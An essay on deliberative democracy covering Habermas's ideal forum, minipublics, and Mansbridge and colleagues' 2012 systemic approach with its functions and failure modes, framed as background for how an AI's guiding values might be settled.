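# Deliberative systems and computed reflection as ways to settle values

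## Deliberative democracy and the ideal forum

Anyone who builds a powerful AI system determines, on purpose or by default, which values will guide it. One proposal is that the system should act on what people would endorse after reflecting on the matter, rather than on what they want now. This leaves open the practical question of who does the reflecting, and how.

Political theorists have worked on a similar question since the 1980s, about laws rather than AI values. In their theory, deliberative democracy, a collective decision gets its authority from the discussion that led to it. Deliberation here means discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against a course of action and are open to changing their minds. A forum is any single site of discussion or decision, such as a parliament, a citizens' assembly or a newspaper's pages.

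### Legitimacy through reasons

Deliberative democracy starts from the problem of why people should obey laws they voted against. In a society with many religions and many ideas of the good life, no shared tradition can answer this. Marit Hammond's *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (2025) gives the usual democratic answer, that political authority stops being coercive when citizens themselves make the laws they obey. Elections alone do not achieve this, because a majority can impose its will without explaining itself, and voters may hold their opinions because someone has misled them or because existing arrangements look too natural to question. Deliberative democrats therefore also require that free and equal citizens be able to justify the decision to one another with reasons the others could accept.

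The best-known statement comes from the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, who argued in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Cohen required only that agreement be possible. He accepted that even under ideal conditions citizens might find no reasons that convince everybody, and would then decide by some form of majority rule. A law can therefore be legitimate even for those who voted against it, provided the winners offered reasons of a kind that an equal could accept. It is not very clear how much this condition demands, and critics have complained that theorists pay too little attention to voting.

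Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, take war as a hard case, since leaders seldom ask legislators to declare one. Yet from October 2002 the Bush administration argued for attacking Iraq, first before the US Congress and later before the United Nations, on the ground that Saddam Hussein had, or could soon have, weapons of mass destruction. The administration recognised that it owed other people reasons, and stating them allowed others to dispute them. Giving reasons is only the minimum, however. A government that has already made up its mind is not deliberating in the sense defined above, even if it argues for its decision in public, and Cohen's standard of agreement among equals requires much more than a hearing.

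A commitment to deliberation may also conflict with a commitment to democracy, as the philosopher Cristina Lafont points out. Nine judges may reason carefully about a law without involving the public, and a referendum may include every adult in the country with almost no reasoning.

### The ideal forum

Theorists of deliberative democracy judge real discussions against an ideal forum, an imagined discussion among free and equal people who are moved only by reasons. The idea comes from the German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). *Rethinking the Systemic Turn in Deliberative Democratic Theory* (Hejny and Andersen, 2016) traces the steps that led him to it, which start far from politics.

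Habermas started from ordinary conversation. When people speak in order to understand one another, each makes claims that the others may challenge and takes on an obligation to back those claims with reasons. Lying and manipulation depend on this practice, because a lie works only on a hearer who takes the speaker to be sincere. Habermas concluded that anyone who argues in earnest has already accepted certain rules. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No pressure, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop anyone from doing so. He called discussion under these rules the ideal speech situation.

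Habermas drew a test for moral norms from these rules. A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences that its general observance would have for each person's interests, and would prefer them to those of the known alternatives. A companion principle holds that a norm is valid only if the people it affects approve of it, or could do so, as "participants in a practical discourse". This requirement of discussion reflects his disagreement with the American philosopher John Rawls. Habermas objected that Rawls let each individual justify basic norms alone, by thinking from an impartial standpoint. He thought people had to work out together, by answering one another, what all of them could accept.

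Cohen, drawing on Habermas, described the ideal as a procedure with four conditions, which Hejny and Andersen list. The participants treat the result as binding and themselves as able to act on it. They rely on reasons, and on no force except that of the better argument. They have equal standing and an equal chance of influence. They aim at an agreement produced by the reasons themselves. One argument for such a procedure is that it would tend to find good answers. As the philosopher David Estlund (2006) puts it in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, the ideal discussion collects many perspectives and arguments and stops wealth and status from skewing the result, so the result tends to follow the weight of the reasons.

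No real discussion meets the conditions. Theorists call the ideal forum a regulative ideal, meaning a standard that people should move toward but cannot fully reach. A chairwoman who notices that the poorer members of a meeting never speak can use the ideal to see that she should bring them into the discussion, even though she will never achieve perfect equality. Habermas made a slightly stronger claim. As Hammond explains it, people who argue have to presuppose that the conditions hold, because someone who was sure that only money counted would have no reason to argue. The presupposition is always partly false, but it still has effects, since citizens who see their democratic rights as a promise only partly kept will press for the rest.

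### Ideal and nonideal theory

Ideal theory concerns what would be right if everyone complied and conditions were good, while nonideal theory concerns what to do when people do not comply or conditions are bad. Estlund's example is the duty not to interrupt. Each person ought to wait for a turn when nearly everyone else does. When interruption is already rampant, a polite person may never get to speak, and the duty may lapse. Estlund thinks that some less demanding standard of civility then replaces it, so there are still limits on how people may behave.

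The distinction bears on the most common complaint about Habermas, repeated in NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026), that his theory of communication ignores imbalances of power. Cohen answered for both of them in a passage in the discussion under Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009). In the ideal, he wrote, unequal power is "stipulated away", meaning that the theorist deliberately removes it to show what discussion would be like without it. This seems right as a defence of ideal theory, but it gives no guidance to people who face unequal power. Estlund explains why they cannot simply copy the ideal as closely as possible. Economists call this the problem of the second-best. When one of several desirable conditions fails, keeping to the others may make matters worse. If one side in a dispute uses money or force to drown out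 the other, and the other side keeps calmly giving reasons, the outcome favours the side that broke the rules. A disruptive protest may then do more for the balance of reasons than politeness would.

### Three phases

Histories of the field usually describe three phases, as Owen and Smith's *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* (2015) does. Early work set out the ideal, and feminist theorists then widened the range of speech that could count as giving reasons. In the empirical phase that followed, researchers studied particular forums: courts, legislatures in open and closed session, and above all minipublics.

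Millions of people cannot talk face to face, so any real forum needs some to stand in for the rest. A minipublic is a small body of citizens, chosen more or less at random, who study an issue, discuss it and report. Hammond shows how the usual design copies the ideal. Organisers draw a stratified random sample (one that matches the population on traits such as age or region) for equality, hand out information to support reasoning, and hire trained facilitators for fairness. In *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, John Dryzek (2017) counted thousands of minipublics around the world, under names such as citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries, consensus conferences and deliberative polls. They vary a good deal. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on electoral reform met over several months, while each jury of the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review examines a single referendum question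 and writes a short statement for voters.

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, claims that policy makers should give weight to its results because they show what the public would support under good conditions for thinking. His argument also depends on what people would think, but he uses a sample of the public to find out.

Dryzek reviews the evidence from inside these forums, which is mixed. Landwehr and Holzinger compared a citizens' conference with a debate in the German parliament, both on embryonic stem cell research. The citizens responded to one another, while the parliamentarians mostly read out prepared statements. Pedrini compared an online citizens' discussion with a parliamentary debate on the same immigration question in Switzerland. The legislators justified their positions much more fully, but the citizens showed more respect for positions they opposed. Niemeyer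 measured whether people who share values and beliefs about an issue also prefer the same policies, and often found the link weak before a minipublic and stronger after it. This is better evidence of reflection than a count of changed minds, since people also change their minds under social pressure. But the evidence covers only minipublics. Researchers can interview volunteers before, during and after a discussion but can rarely do that with members of parliament, so nobody has shown that legislators fail to reflect in the same way.

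Owen and Smith also accept the complaint that researchers in this phase too often examined one forum at a time and paid little attention to the politics around it. The third phase, the systemic turn, took shape in a 2012 essay in which Jane Mansbridge and seven co-authors argued that no single forum, however well designed, could make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate.

The theory did not develop as neatly as this sequence suggests. Habermas's 1996 book already distinguished how the public forms opinions from how parliaments make decisions, and emphasized how those opinions reach parliaments. The *Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy* concedes that, in the 2000s, students of the field more or less imagined the unity of the early theory. Dryzek rejects the idea of successive generations and treats the phases as parts of one continuing discussion. Hejny and Andersen argue that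 a story of successive phases makes the ideal look settled when it never was. Habermas described conversation between people who can answer each other, and then a society-wide exchange of opinion that no one in particular conducts. He left it unclear whether many good conversations simply add up to that exchange or something else has to connect them. On Hejny and Andersen's reading, Gutmann and Thompson treat the two levels as nearly the same.

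### Was the ideal ever a blueprint?

Theorists also disagree about whether the ideal speech situation was meant as a design for real institutions. Peter Levine describes a popular picture in which Habermas wants society to come as close as possible to this ideal, practitioners model citizens' juries on it, and critics call Habermas utopian. Levine grants that the picture has some basis, but it leaves out Habermas's career-long work as a sociologist on markets, courts, firms and legislatures.

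The question matters because some of the strongest objections are to using the ideal forum as a blueprint. Iris Marion Young argued that a model of good discussion based on one exacting style of argument favours people used to that style and excludes those who speak differently. Chantal Mouffe went further, arguing that political conflict is permanent, that any terrain claimed to be neutral conceals the power that shaped it, and that even aiming at the ideal does harm by making that power look natural. Hammond replies that both critics' objections apply to the practice of staging near-ideal discussions but not to the theory, which was always meant to expose hidden domination.

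The textual evidence on Habermas favours Hammond. Habermas wrote in 1996 that the ideal procedure could not be a model for all social institutions, because democratic procedure operates in surroundings it cannot regulate, and late in life he called the blueprint reading a "persistent misunderstanding". Hammond also argues against citizens' assemblies using Habermas's remark that a body convened to work through an agenda is better at choosing among solutions than at noticing problems missing from that agenda. But in *Political Communication in Media Society* (2006) Habermas defended the claim that his model applies to real politics, and in *Interview with Jürgen Habermas* (2018) he spoke of a democratic process that "as a whole is filtered through deliberation".

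Habermas was rejecting a passage in Cohen's 1989 essay, which says that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure "so far as possible". The practitioners who build forums on that pattern have therefore not simply misread the founders. Estlund's case against mirroring is the better argument, at least once the pattern extends beyond formal meetings. He imagines Kurt, who has the money to run a small press and publishes poems by himself and his friends. Other poets lack this access, which breaks the rule of equality, but a society that enforced the rule everywhere would lose Kurt's books. Estlund still wants the most formal settings, such as the meetings in which legislators decide, to mirror the ideal. Elsewhere he uses the ideal to work out what has gone wrong.

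If legitimacy depends on what free and equal people could agree to, it may seem that nobody has to hold the discussion, as long as someone can work out how it would end. Computed reflection, the rival to actual deliberation, is based on this idea. A computer runs a specified procedure, and its output counts as what people would value after reflection. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

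## The 2012 case for judging the whole system

Computed reflection would give the whole job of settling values to one procedure. In "A systemic approach to deliberative democracy", the opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* (2012), Mansbridge and seven co-authors doubted that any one forum could do the whole job even for one country's laws. The co-authors were James Bohman, Simone Chambers, Thomas Christiano, Archon Fung, John Parkinson, Dennis Thompson and Mark Warren.

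Mansbridge had introduced the term "deliberative system" in 1999. Parkinson and Mansbridge recall in the preface that the book grew out of a conference in York in June 2009, and that participants worked on the opening chapter at a second meeting at Harvard in December 2010. Mansbridge drafted the chapter from the others' contributions and oversaw many revisions. All eight endorsed the result, though they noted that each would have put the arguments somewhat differently alone. This probably explains why the essay is so general. It offers an approach that theorists with different ideas of good deliberation can all use, and the eight deny that it is a free-standing theory of deliberative democracy. Dean and colleagues (2019) describe systems thinking as predominant in the field and name the essay among its most prominent versions. Owen and Smith, who also raise the main objections to the essay,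 call it an important first attempt at a synthesis.

### What a deliberative system is

Mansbridge and colleagues define a system as a set of different parts that depend on one another to some degree, often with a division of labour, and that together form a complex whole. The parts have to differ because some do work that others cannot do as well, and they have to be connected so that a change in one brings about changes in some of the others. The system is deliberative when people in it deal with political conflicts and problems through talk, which includes arguing, demonstrating, expressing and persuading. In a good deliberative system, people persuade one another by raising relevant considerations instead of suppressing or thoughtlessly neglecting them.

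The parts of a deliberative system include parliaments, government agencies, courts, parties, unions, companies, churches, universities, newspapers, social media, protest movements and conversations between friends. The definition is intentionally loose. A part need not have a function or affect every other part. Several parts may share a function, so no single part has to perform it as well as possible. The system may also lack a clear boundary. A researcher can therefore treat a school or a hospital as a deliberative system of its own, but almost any group of people who talk could also qualify, so the definition needs some limits.

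Mansbridge and colleagues consider only systems that are at least loosely democratic, though people also deliberate in the Catholic Church, in scientific communities and under authoritarian governments. Within that limit, a researcher can draw the boundary around an institution, such as a state or an international body, or around an issue, such as health care. The talk must also deal with matters of common concern, and people must at some point ask what is to be done, which excludes purely theoretical discussion. What counts as a common concern is disputed, and Mansbridge had earlier built the dispute into her definition by describing such concerns as the issues the public ought to discuss.

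Inside these limits the essay distinguishes four arenas:

- the binding decisions of the state, which include both making a law and carrying it out;
- activities that directly prepare those decisions, such as committee hearings;
- informal talk about those decisions;
- formal or informal talk about common concerns on which nobody is seeking a binding decision by the state.

Mansbridge and colleagues depart from Habermas mainly by including an arena outside state decisions. He put the legislature at the centre and informal discussion at the periphery, and many later writers drew deliberative systems as rings around the state. They agree that the state has final authority in a polity, and that it makes much deliberation possible by protecting free speech and paying for universities. But they deny that all discussion is aimed at the state. For example, the West German state largely shut environmental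 activists out of its consultations from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and the activists went on to produce some of the most searching green criticism of the economy.

People can also decide things without the state, sometimes without anyone noticing at the time. Mansbridge calls these decisions by accretion. The essay's main example is the now widespread view that refusing to hire people because of their race or gender is unjust. Some binding state decisions contributed to it, but so did hundreds or millions of decisions by individuals and institutions, made amid wide discussion. No one can point to the day society decided. Yet Mansbridge and her co-authors think it fair to say, in a general way, that a majority has decided when it changes its norms and practices and puts social pressure on those who do not follow. Other examples are agreements in parts of Africa to give up genital cutting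 and the spread of the idea of sustainable development.

This matters for any proposal about settling values, since much moral change seems to happen this way, without a vote. The essay's evidence is also hardest to check here, because norms can shift through fashion, fear or economic interest as well as argument. Mansbridge and colleagues say that the word "decision" fits best when people have discussed the pros and cons extensively, and their argument depends mostly on this qualification. Without a moment of decision, it is hard to tell whether the discussion caused the change or only accompanied it.

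### The three functions

To judge a system, one needs to know what it is for. Theorists disagree about the goals of deliberation, so Mansbridge and colleagues chose three functions that they expected to be fairly uncontroversial in general terms. They say the systemic approach would also work with a different set.

The epistemic function is to produce preferences, opinions and decisions that are properly informed by facts and logic and come from real consideration of the relevant reasons. Those reasons should be drawn from all sides and weighed appropriately. They include other people's preferences and opinions, because the decisions concern everyone. A government that had perfect technical information but didn't know what its citizens want would therefore still fail at this function.

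The ethical function of a deliberative system is to promote mutual respect among citizens. Respect has practical value because people who despise one another stop listening, but the essay also treats it as a good in itself. It is more closely tied to deliberation than other ethical goods are. Deliberating with someone means seeing them as a source of reasons and claims, and anyone who refuses to see others this way has ruled out being moved by what they say. Respect also excludes domination, because a person who can command another has no need to give reasons. Mansbridge and colleagues admit that people disagree about what respect requires and how much it should count.

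The democratic function is to include people in the process on equal terms. At a minimum, the system must not systematically exclude any citizens without a strong justification that everyone, including those excluded, could reasonably accept. It should also actively help people take part. The process generates no deliberative democratic legitimacy for the people it excludes.

When a system performs all three functions, its decisions are reasonably sound, people reach them with mutual respect, and everyone has a part in them. Mansbridge and colleagues think this gives the best chance that people who share a common fate will willingly accept the terms on which they cooperate. But the functions can conflict. A closed meeting of specialists may reach a better-informed decision than an open meeting but include far fewer people. Mansbridge and colleagues don't rank the functions. Some theorists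 will put respect far above sound decisions, and the co-authors expect people to work out many such conflicts by deliberating, provisionally and case by case. That seems reasonable, but the deliberation that settles how much inclusion matters then takes place within a system that may already be leaving some people out.

### The argument and the two-tier test

The case for looking at whole systems runs through the essay without being set out in one place. It can be put as follows.

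1. The legitimacy of a democracy depends in part on how well citizens and their representatives deliberate.
2. No single forum, however well designed, has enough capacity for deliberation to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions.
3. Political judgments are so complex that people have to divide the work of making them among many forums and then combine the results.
4. When forums divide the work in this way, one forum can make good the defects of another, and it can also weaken another.
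5. The quality of a forum taken alone therefore does not show how much that forum adds to the legitimacy of the decisions, or takes away from it.
6. So anyone who wants to assess a democracy's deliberation must judge the whole system as well as each of its parts.

The second premise rests mainly on scale. People can deliberate face to face only in small groups, and parliamentary debate covers only the discussion that states organise. The premise also rests on human limits, since people have little time and can listen to only a few others at once. A computer might not share those limits, so the premise is not automatically a reason to reject computed reflection. The premise is about most decisions, not all, so one excellent assembly might be enough to settle one question.

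The third premise applies better to computed reflection. Mansbridge and colleagues say that political judgment involves many uncertain facts and competing moral requirements, and that many people's wills must be brought together or opposed. They think it virtually impossible to conceive of a political system that does not divide this labour. More computing power would help with the facts, but it is less clear that it would help with the rest.

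Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise, which is only that forums can compensate for one another's defects. A few plausible cases are enough to support it. The conclusion follows, because if compensation is possible, an assessor has to look for it. But it does not follow that the defects of any particular system actually cancel out, which is a factual question that requires checking that system.

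The conclusion gives a two-tier test in which an assessor judges each part and, separately, the whole system with all its parts interacting. Many useful forums would fail if held to the rules of the ideal forum, in which anyone may introduce any assertion. Judges tell jurors which evidence they may consider, journals hide authors' names from reviewers, legislatures stop accepting amendments after a bill's final reading, and negotiators discuss sensitive matters behind closed doors. Each rule restricts discussion in one place to improve the overall result, and the whole system can score well on the three functions even though not every part fully performs them.

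The test can also count against a forum. A legislature's careful and well-informed debate about reducing the deficit looks good when judged alone. It looks less adequate if a few rich donors pay for the legislators' campaigns, or if the press has said a great deal about the dangers of debt and hardly anything about the harm that cuts would do to the poorest citizens. In the European Union, by contrast, Mansbridge and colleagues find two defective parts that help each other somewhat. Elites conduct most of the serious discussion of EU-wide matters, with expertise and a good deal of mutual accommodation, while national media and politicians organise a public debate that brings in perspectives the elites might miss. Mansbridge and colleagues still call the system far from ideal epistemically.

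### How parts make up for one another, and how they get in the way

Mansbridge and colleagues call two parts of a system complementary when each makes up for what the other lacks, which they describe as two wrongs making a right. Two partisan newspapers may both be unfair, but together they may bring out facts and views that a newspaper aiming at the middle would never raise. Someone who reads only one gets little of this benefit, so the papers complement each other only if somebody reads both or journalists at each paper answer the other.

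The 2012 paper's clearest example is partisan heckling in the British House of Commons. Members shout over one another, which breaks many standards of good deliberation. But a British government with a majority makes nearly all the major decisions. Its opponents usually cannot outvote it, but they can embarrass it. Heckling gives them a reason to look for flaws in what ministers say, and the exchanges may also sharpen the argument outside parliament. So the House of Commons may fall short on mutual respect while helping the wider system serve its epistemic function.

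Activist enclaves are the other main example. In these groups, members of a social movement talk mostly to each other, and they are often closed to opposing ideas and rude about opponents. The essay compares enclaves to hothouses because new ideas that go against what most people believe may need protection early on. In a mixed discussion, the majority would dismiss them before anyone had worked them out. Enclaves are beneficial only if the activists later take their ideas to a wider public, where other people test them.

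A system can also divide the work into stages. Discussion may be open at first and narrow as a decision approaches, and people in one forum may test arguments that others first made elsewhere. The co-authors call a good system self-correcting in this sense. They also want some redundancy, so that when one part fails at an important task, another can take it over or develop the ability to do so. When one part goes to excess, checks and balances should lead other parts to counter it. The co-authors do not claim to predict which part will respond, or when.

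Displacement, the opposite of complementarity, happens when a forum that is good in itself pushes out another useful one. If everyone treats a constitutional court as the place for serious argument about rights, legislators may take their own duty to deliberate less seriously. A well-designed minipublic may displace parties or social movements, as citizens' juries on health care in the United Kingdom partly did to existing advocacy groups. According to the essay, displacement is sometimes what a system needs, for instance when the displaced groups had too much influence.

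Redundancy and displacement may be hard to tell apart in practice. A court that can correct a legislature's mistakes is a useful backup, but it also lets the legislature be careless. Mansbridge and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it suggests that adding forums will not always make a system safer.

A practice can also do good in one place and harm when it spreads. Candidates in an election stress their differences, refuse to compromise and try to defeat their opponents, which may be proper during a campaign. When campaigning becomes permanent, legislators carry these habits into government and find it harder to agree. This favours the status quo, because changing the law usually requires some people to compromise.

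### Experts and the media

The essay applies this approach to experts, protest and the political media, which theorists had often ignored or considered incompatible with deliberative democracy.

Every large organisation relies on experts, and this reliance weakens each of the three functions. Citizens who leave a subject to experts may stay ignorant of it, and the experts may be biased, attached to technically attractive models, or unaware of how marginalised groups live. Hospital planners in Chicago in the 1950s, for example, did not consider how their choice of site would affect a campaign for racial integration. Experts may also come to look down on the public, which then looks down on them. If only experts discuss the means, the public gradually loses control over the ends, because people often find out what they want while arguing about how to get it.

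Mansbridge and colleagues look for remedies beyond the experts' meeting, whereas a theorist who looked only at the meeting would have to choose between letting the public in and keeping it out. Experts answer to their peers, who can demand a justification that a layperson could not assess, although a whole profession may share the same bias. People who understand both sides can translate between experts and citizens. Political parties choose their own experts and hold them to account, so a citizen who has good reason to trust a party has some reason to trust its experts. Sometimes citizens are the experts. For example, rural women in Nepal collect most of the wood and know which parts of the forest are disturbed, and new forms of participation that let them share this knowledge have helped to correct the professionals' mistakes.

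Randomly selected citizens can advise everyone else. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested a third house of the US Congress, made up of people chosen by lot as in ancient Athens, though he did not expect anyone to create it. Minipublics now do part of what he had in mind, since other citizens may take their conclusions as a sign of what they would think themselves if they studied the issue. Fishkin makes a similar claim for deliberative polls, but the 2012 essay treats the minipublic as one source of advice among several and counts its effect on parties and advocacy groups in the assessment.

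The media link the other parts of the system. Few citizens read transcripts of parliamentary debates, so they learn from journalists what legislators said and what people elsewhere in the country think. Deliberative theorists use the term transmission for the passage of reasons and proposals from one forum to another, above all from the public to those who decide. If transmission breaks down, it hardly matters how good the individual forums are. The essay gives a rather pessimistic account of the media. Commercial media have little incentive to report how a forum reasoned, as press coverage of citizens' assemblies on voting reform in two Canadian provinces illustrates. Partisan outlets improve the flow of ideas when each side looks for the other's mistakes, but Mansbridge and colleagues observed that many falsehoods survive this scrutiny. They also worried that the internet was sorting people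 into like-minded audiences. In their view, a person who spreads outright lies does not become useful just because somebody else may correct the lies.

### Protest

A demonstration would fail if a theorist judged it as though it were a meeting, because protest seems to break the rules of the ideal forum in several ways. Protesters may coerce people by threatening to make life harder for them until they meet the protesters' demands. Their slogans simplify the issues. They may also shout down speakers, which prevents respectful discussion.

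Mansbridge and colleagues argue that protest helps most clearly when it corrects or draws attention to a failure in one of the three functions. Protesters may spread new facts, or give influence to people whom those in power had been able to ignore. Such a protest may still reduce mutual respect. The essay accepts this trade-off, since in some situations civility may have to decrease for inclusion to increase. Estlund's argument about the second-best has a similar structure.

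A protest does harm overall when it damages public discussion more than it improves it. The essay's examples are certain protests by the American radical left and by the Tea Party, a conservative movement of the time. These protests improve the system if one can reasonably understand them as giving voice to a minority the public had long ignored, or as bringing more and better information into public argument. The co-authors call this "a big if". They add that even if these movements brought in new voices, one might still conclude that they did more harm than good, because aggressive protests can create an atmosphere where other people no longer want to deliberate. To decide, an analyst would need to know which inequalities the protesters reduced, in the short run and the long run, and how much they discouraged others from speaking.

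Context can change what kind of act something is. A company's publicity campaign for laws that weaken unions may not be coercive on its own. The essay suggests that the campaign may become coercive if other people are intimidating union members at the same time.

Mansbridge and colleagues insist on criteria to avoid a mistake in older social science. Functionalists explained institutions by what they contributed to the society around them, and with enough ingenuity one can find a contribution for anything. A riot can draw attention to a problem, and a lie can provoke someone into stating the truth. If the systemic approach worked this way, it would justify whatever exists and could not be used to criticise anyone. Criteria prevent this only if some practices can fail to meet them.

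A system can, at least in principle, fail to serve the three functions. But the essay doesn't specify how much lost respect a given gain in inclusion is worth, so supporters and opponents of a protest can apply the same criteria to the same facts and disagree. The co-authors also admit that a full theory would have to define where persuasion ends and pressure begins, and that they only sketch how one might do this. Their criteria seem to me more useful for identifying which facts bear on the question than for answering it.

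### Five ways a system fails

The essay's ideal is a "loosely coupled" group of institutions and practices, where coupling means how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. For one forum to make up for the faults of another, the people in it need to be able to think differently, hear what others have said, and act on it. Each of the five defects that Mansbridge and colleagues describe takes away one or more of these abilities.

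#### Tight coupling

When the parts of the system are too tightly coupled, they all make the same mistake. The essay compares this to groupthink, the tendency of a small group to stop questioning itself, but on the scale of whole institutions. In only a sentence or so, the co-authors give the example of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. They say that nationalism or xenophobia can come to drive people in every part of the system, and that in this case the better argument could not take hold in any institution.

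The history fits this in many respects. On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from designated areas. The army then removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians reviewed the policy for Congress in the 1980s in *Personal Justice Denied*. General John DeWitt, who had asked for the power, believed that ancestry determined loyalty, and he took the absence of sabotage as a sign that sabotage was coming. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), a divided Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had not reported for removal. The majority deferred to the army's judgment. The Commission concluded that if the judges had looked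 hard at the facts, they would have found nothing to support that judgment.

Even a change of mind among senior officials had little effect. By the spring of 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and others had concluded that there was no longer any justification for keeping loyal citizens away from the coast, but they did not say so publicly. Stimson made this case to Roosevelt and the cabinet in May 1944, and Roosevelt would not act until after the November election. The Commission attributed the delay to politics.

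But parts of the government did have the better argument. Neal Katyal, who served as Acting Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, described in *Confession of Error* what his wartime predecessor had done. By the time the cases reached the Court, the Solicitor General had learned of the Ringle Report, a naval intelligence study. It found that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans might pose a threat, and that the authorities already knew of the most dangerous or held them in custody. Department of Justice lawyers warned that keeping quiet about the report might come close to suppressing evidence. The Solicitor General did not tell the Court about it, or that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had discredited stories of Japanese Americans signalling to submarines by radio.

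So the essay's sentence is slightly too simple. Fear passed easily between the army, the politicians and the judges, while the evidence against it stayed with the officials who had it. The system was too tightly coupled for fear and hardly coupled at all for evidence, so coupling is not a single quantity that a designer could set at the right level.

On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court ruled unanimously, but on narrow grounds, in another case that the government could not hold an admittedly loyal citizen in a camp. Further correction came too slowly to be of much use to the people the system had wronged. Courts overturned the wartime convictions only in the 1980s, about forty years later, and the Supreme Court did not acknowledge that *Korematsu* was wrong until 2018, more than seventy years after the decision, according to The National Law Journal's *Acknowledging Judicial Errors*.

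#### Decoupling

Parts of a deliberative system are decoupled when good reasons from one part don't reach the others or have no effect there. Mansbridge and colleagues give the example of governments in financial difficulty, which must decide whose taxes to raise and which services to cut. Proposals come from expert commissions, courts, universities, foundations and citizens' discussions. Ideally, people in each part would consider the others' reasons and gradually move towards the good ones, at least provisionally. In practice, legislators who have not worked on the issue may respond only to a favourite project in their district or to a small group that opposes any tax increase. Another example is the resistance of some American legislators and interest groups to scientists' data on global warming. The scientists' reasons had reached the legislators, who did not want to act on them, so better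 communication alone would not have fixed the problem.

#### Institutional and social domination

Institutional domination occurs when one part of the system controls all the others. It is starkest in authoritarian countries, where a state, a party or a leader controls the government, the media and civil associations. Democracies can suffer from a weaker form, and the essay's example is Silvio Berlusconi, whose companies controlled major Italian media while he was prime minister. Journalists are supposed to scrutinise the government, which is hard to do when its head owns the outlets they work for.

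In social domination, a single interest or class has too much influence in many institutions at once. This is harder to see because no institution has to control another. The rich can pay for political campaigns, own newspapers, support associations that agree with them and fund university research. Each forum may look independent, so a citizen who hears the same view from a politician, a newspaper and a professor may count this as three separate pieces of evidence, although it is closer to one if the same money funds all three. Mansbridge and colleagues think this is especially harmful when wealth changes the balance of reasons in several forums. An assessor who examined the forums one by one could miss it.

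#### Entrenched partisanship

The last defect is a division so deep, by ideology, ethnicity, religion or anything else, that people will not listen to any position from outside their own group. This differs from the partisanship of newspapers, zealous advocates and rowdy protesters, which the essay has already defended. Advocates need not be open to changing their own minds, but the citizens, legislators or officials they address must be willing to weigh what they hear. Civil disobedience in the segregated American South made part of the wider public reconsider whether segregation was just. If that public had already made up its mind, or had refused to think about the question any further, the protesters would not have advanced the discussion.

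The argument about compensation has a limit, because heckling, enclaves and protest all depend on an audience that deliberates better than the people it listens to. By the essay's own account, a system can therefore contain many undeliberative parts, but it cannot be made up entirely of them.

### What the essay leaves undone

Mansbridge and colleagues list the functions a system should perform. They acknowledge that an assessor would also need "a template to evaluate the conditions" that support each function, but they decline to supply one. This leaves a considerable gap, because two people may agree that decisions should take proper account of the facts and still disagree about whether legislators reason better in public or in private. Mansbridge and colleagues leave that question open, saying that a forum may weigh reasons well with or without publicity, although the absence of publicity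 often limits how well it can do so.

They also do not test any of their claims. They say that they have "not attempted at all" to examine empirically when undeliberative practices help a system and when they hurt it, or to explore in detail how the functions interact. To establish the benefits of heckling, for example, a researcher would have to show that ministers face better scrutiny in a parliament that tolerates heckling than in a similar one that does not, and then that the improvement reaches public debate or the decisions themselves. The story about the House of Commons is plausible, but one could just as easily tell a story in which heckling drives thoughtful people out of politics and teaches the public to despise its representatives.

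Parkinson returned to part of this problem in a later chapter, also called *Deliberative Systems*. He still considered it an open question what makes a system "deliberative" rather than something else. He proposed looking at power, especially the power to set the agenda, and treating a system as a process in which people pursue their purposes over time. The 2012 essay had mostly described a system as a set of institutions and the links between them.

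## How the work can be divided among forums

Mansbridge and her co-authors expect a good system to divide its work among many forums, but they do not specify who should do what. Other theorists had proposed divisions that would lead to different verdicts on the same system.

Suppose a city council must decide whether to close a smelter that employs 2,000 people and pollutes the air in the poorest district. An expert committee studies the emissions, residents of the district blockade the smelter's gates, and a citizens' assembly meets for six weekends. An assessor scores each of these three sites from 0 to 1 on the three functions described in the 2012 essay. The case and the scores are invented to show how the sites differ.

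| Site (invented scores) | Epistemic | Ethical | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Protest movement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Citizens' assembly | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

No site reaches 0.8 on all three functions, so none is adequate to settle the matter alone, but each function has a site that scores 0.9. Crediting the city with the best score on each function gives it 0.9 on all three, while averaging the sites gives it 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53. The case for dividing the work depends on using something close to the best-score method. The models below can be read as different conditions for using it.

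### Two tracks

Habermas's two-track model, from his 1996 book, separates forming opinions from forming a will, meaning a binding decision. People form opinions in the informal public sphere, through conversation, associations and the press, while representatives make binding decisions in formal institutions. The opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge describes the informal sphere as relatively "wild" and its publics as "weak", in that they cannot bind anyone.

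Transmission connects the informal and formal tracks. Neblo and White (2018) explain in *Politics in Translation* that Habermas requires the power people generate by talking to one another to start in civil society and return there. An assessor who followed him would ask whether the residents' complaint reached the council and whether councillors then argued about it seriously. The residents' low score for respect would matter little, since the informal track isn't expected to be orderly.

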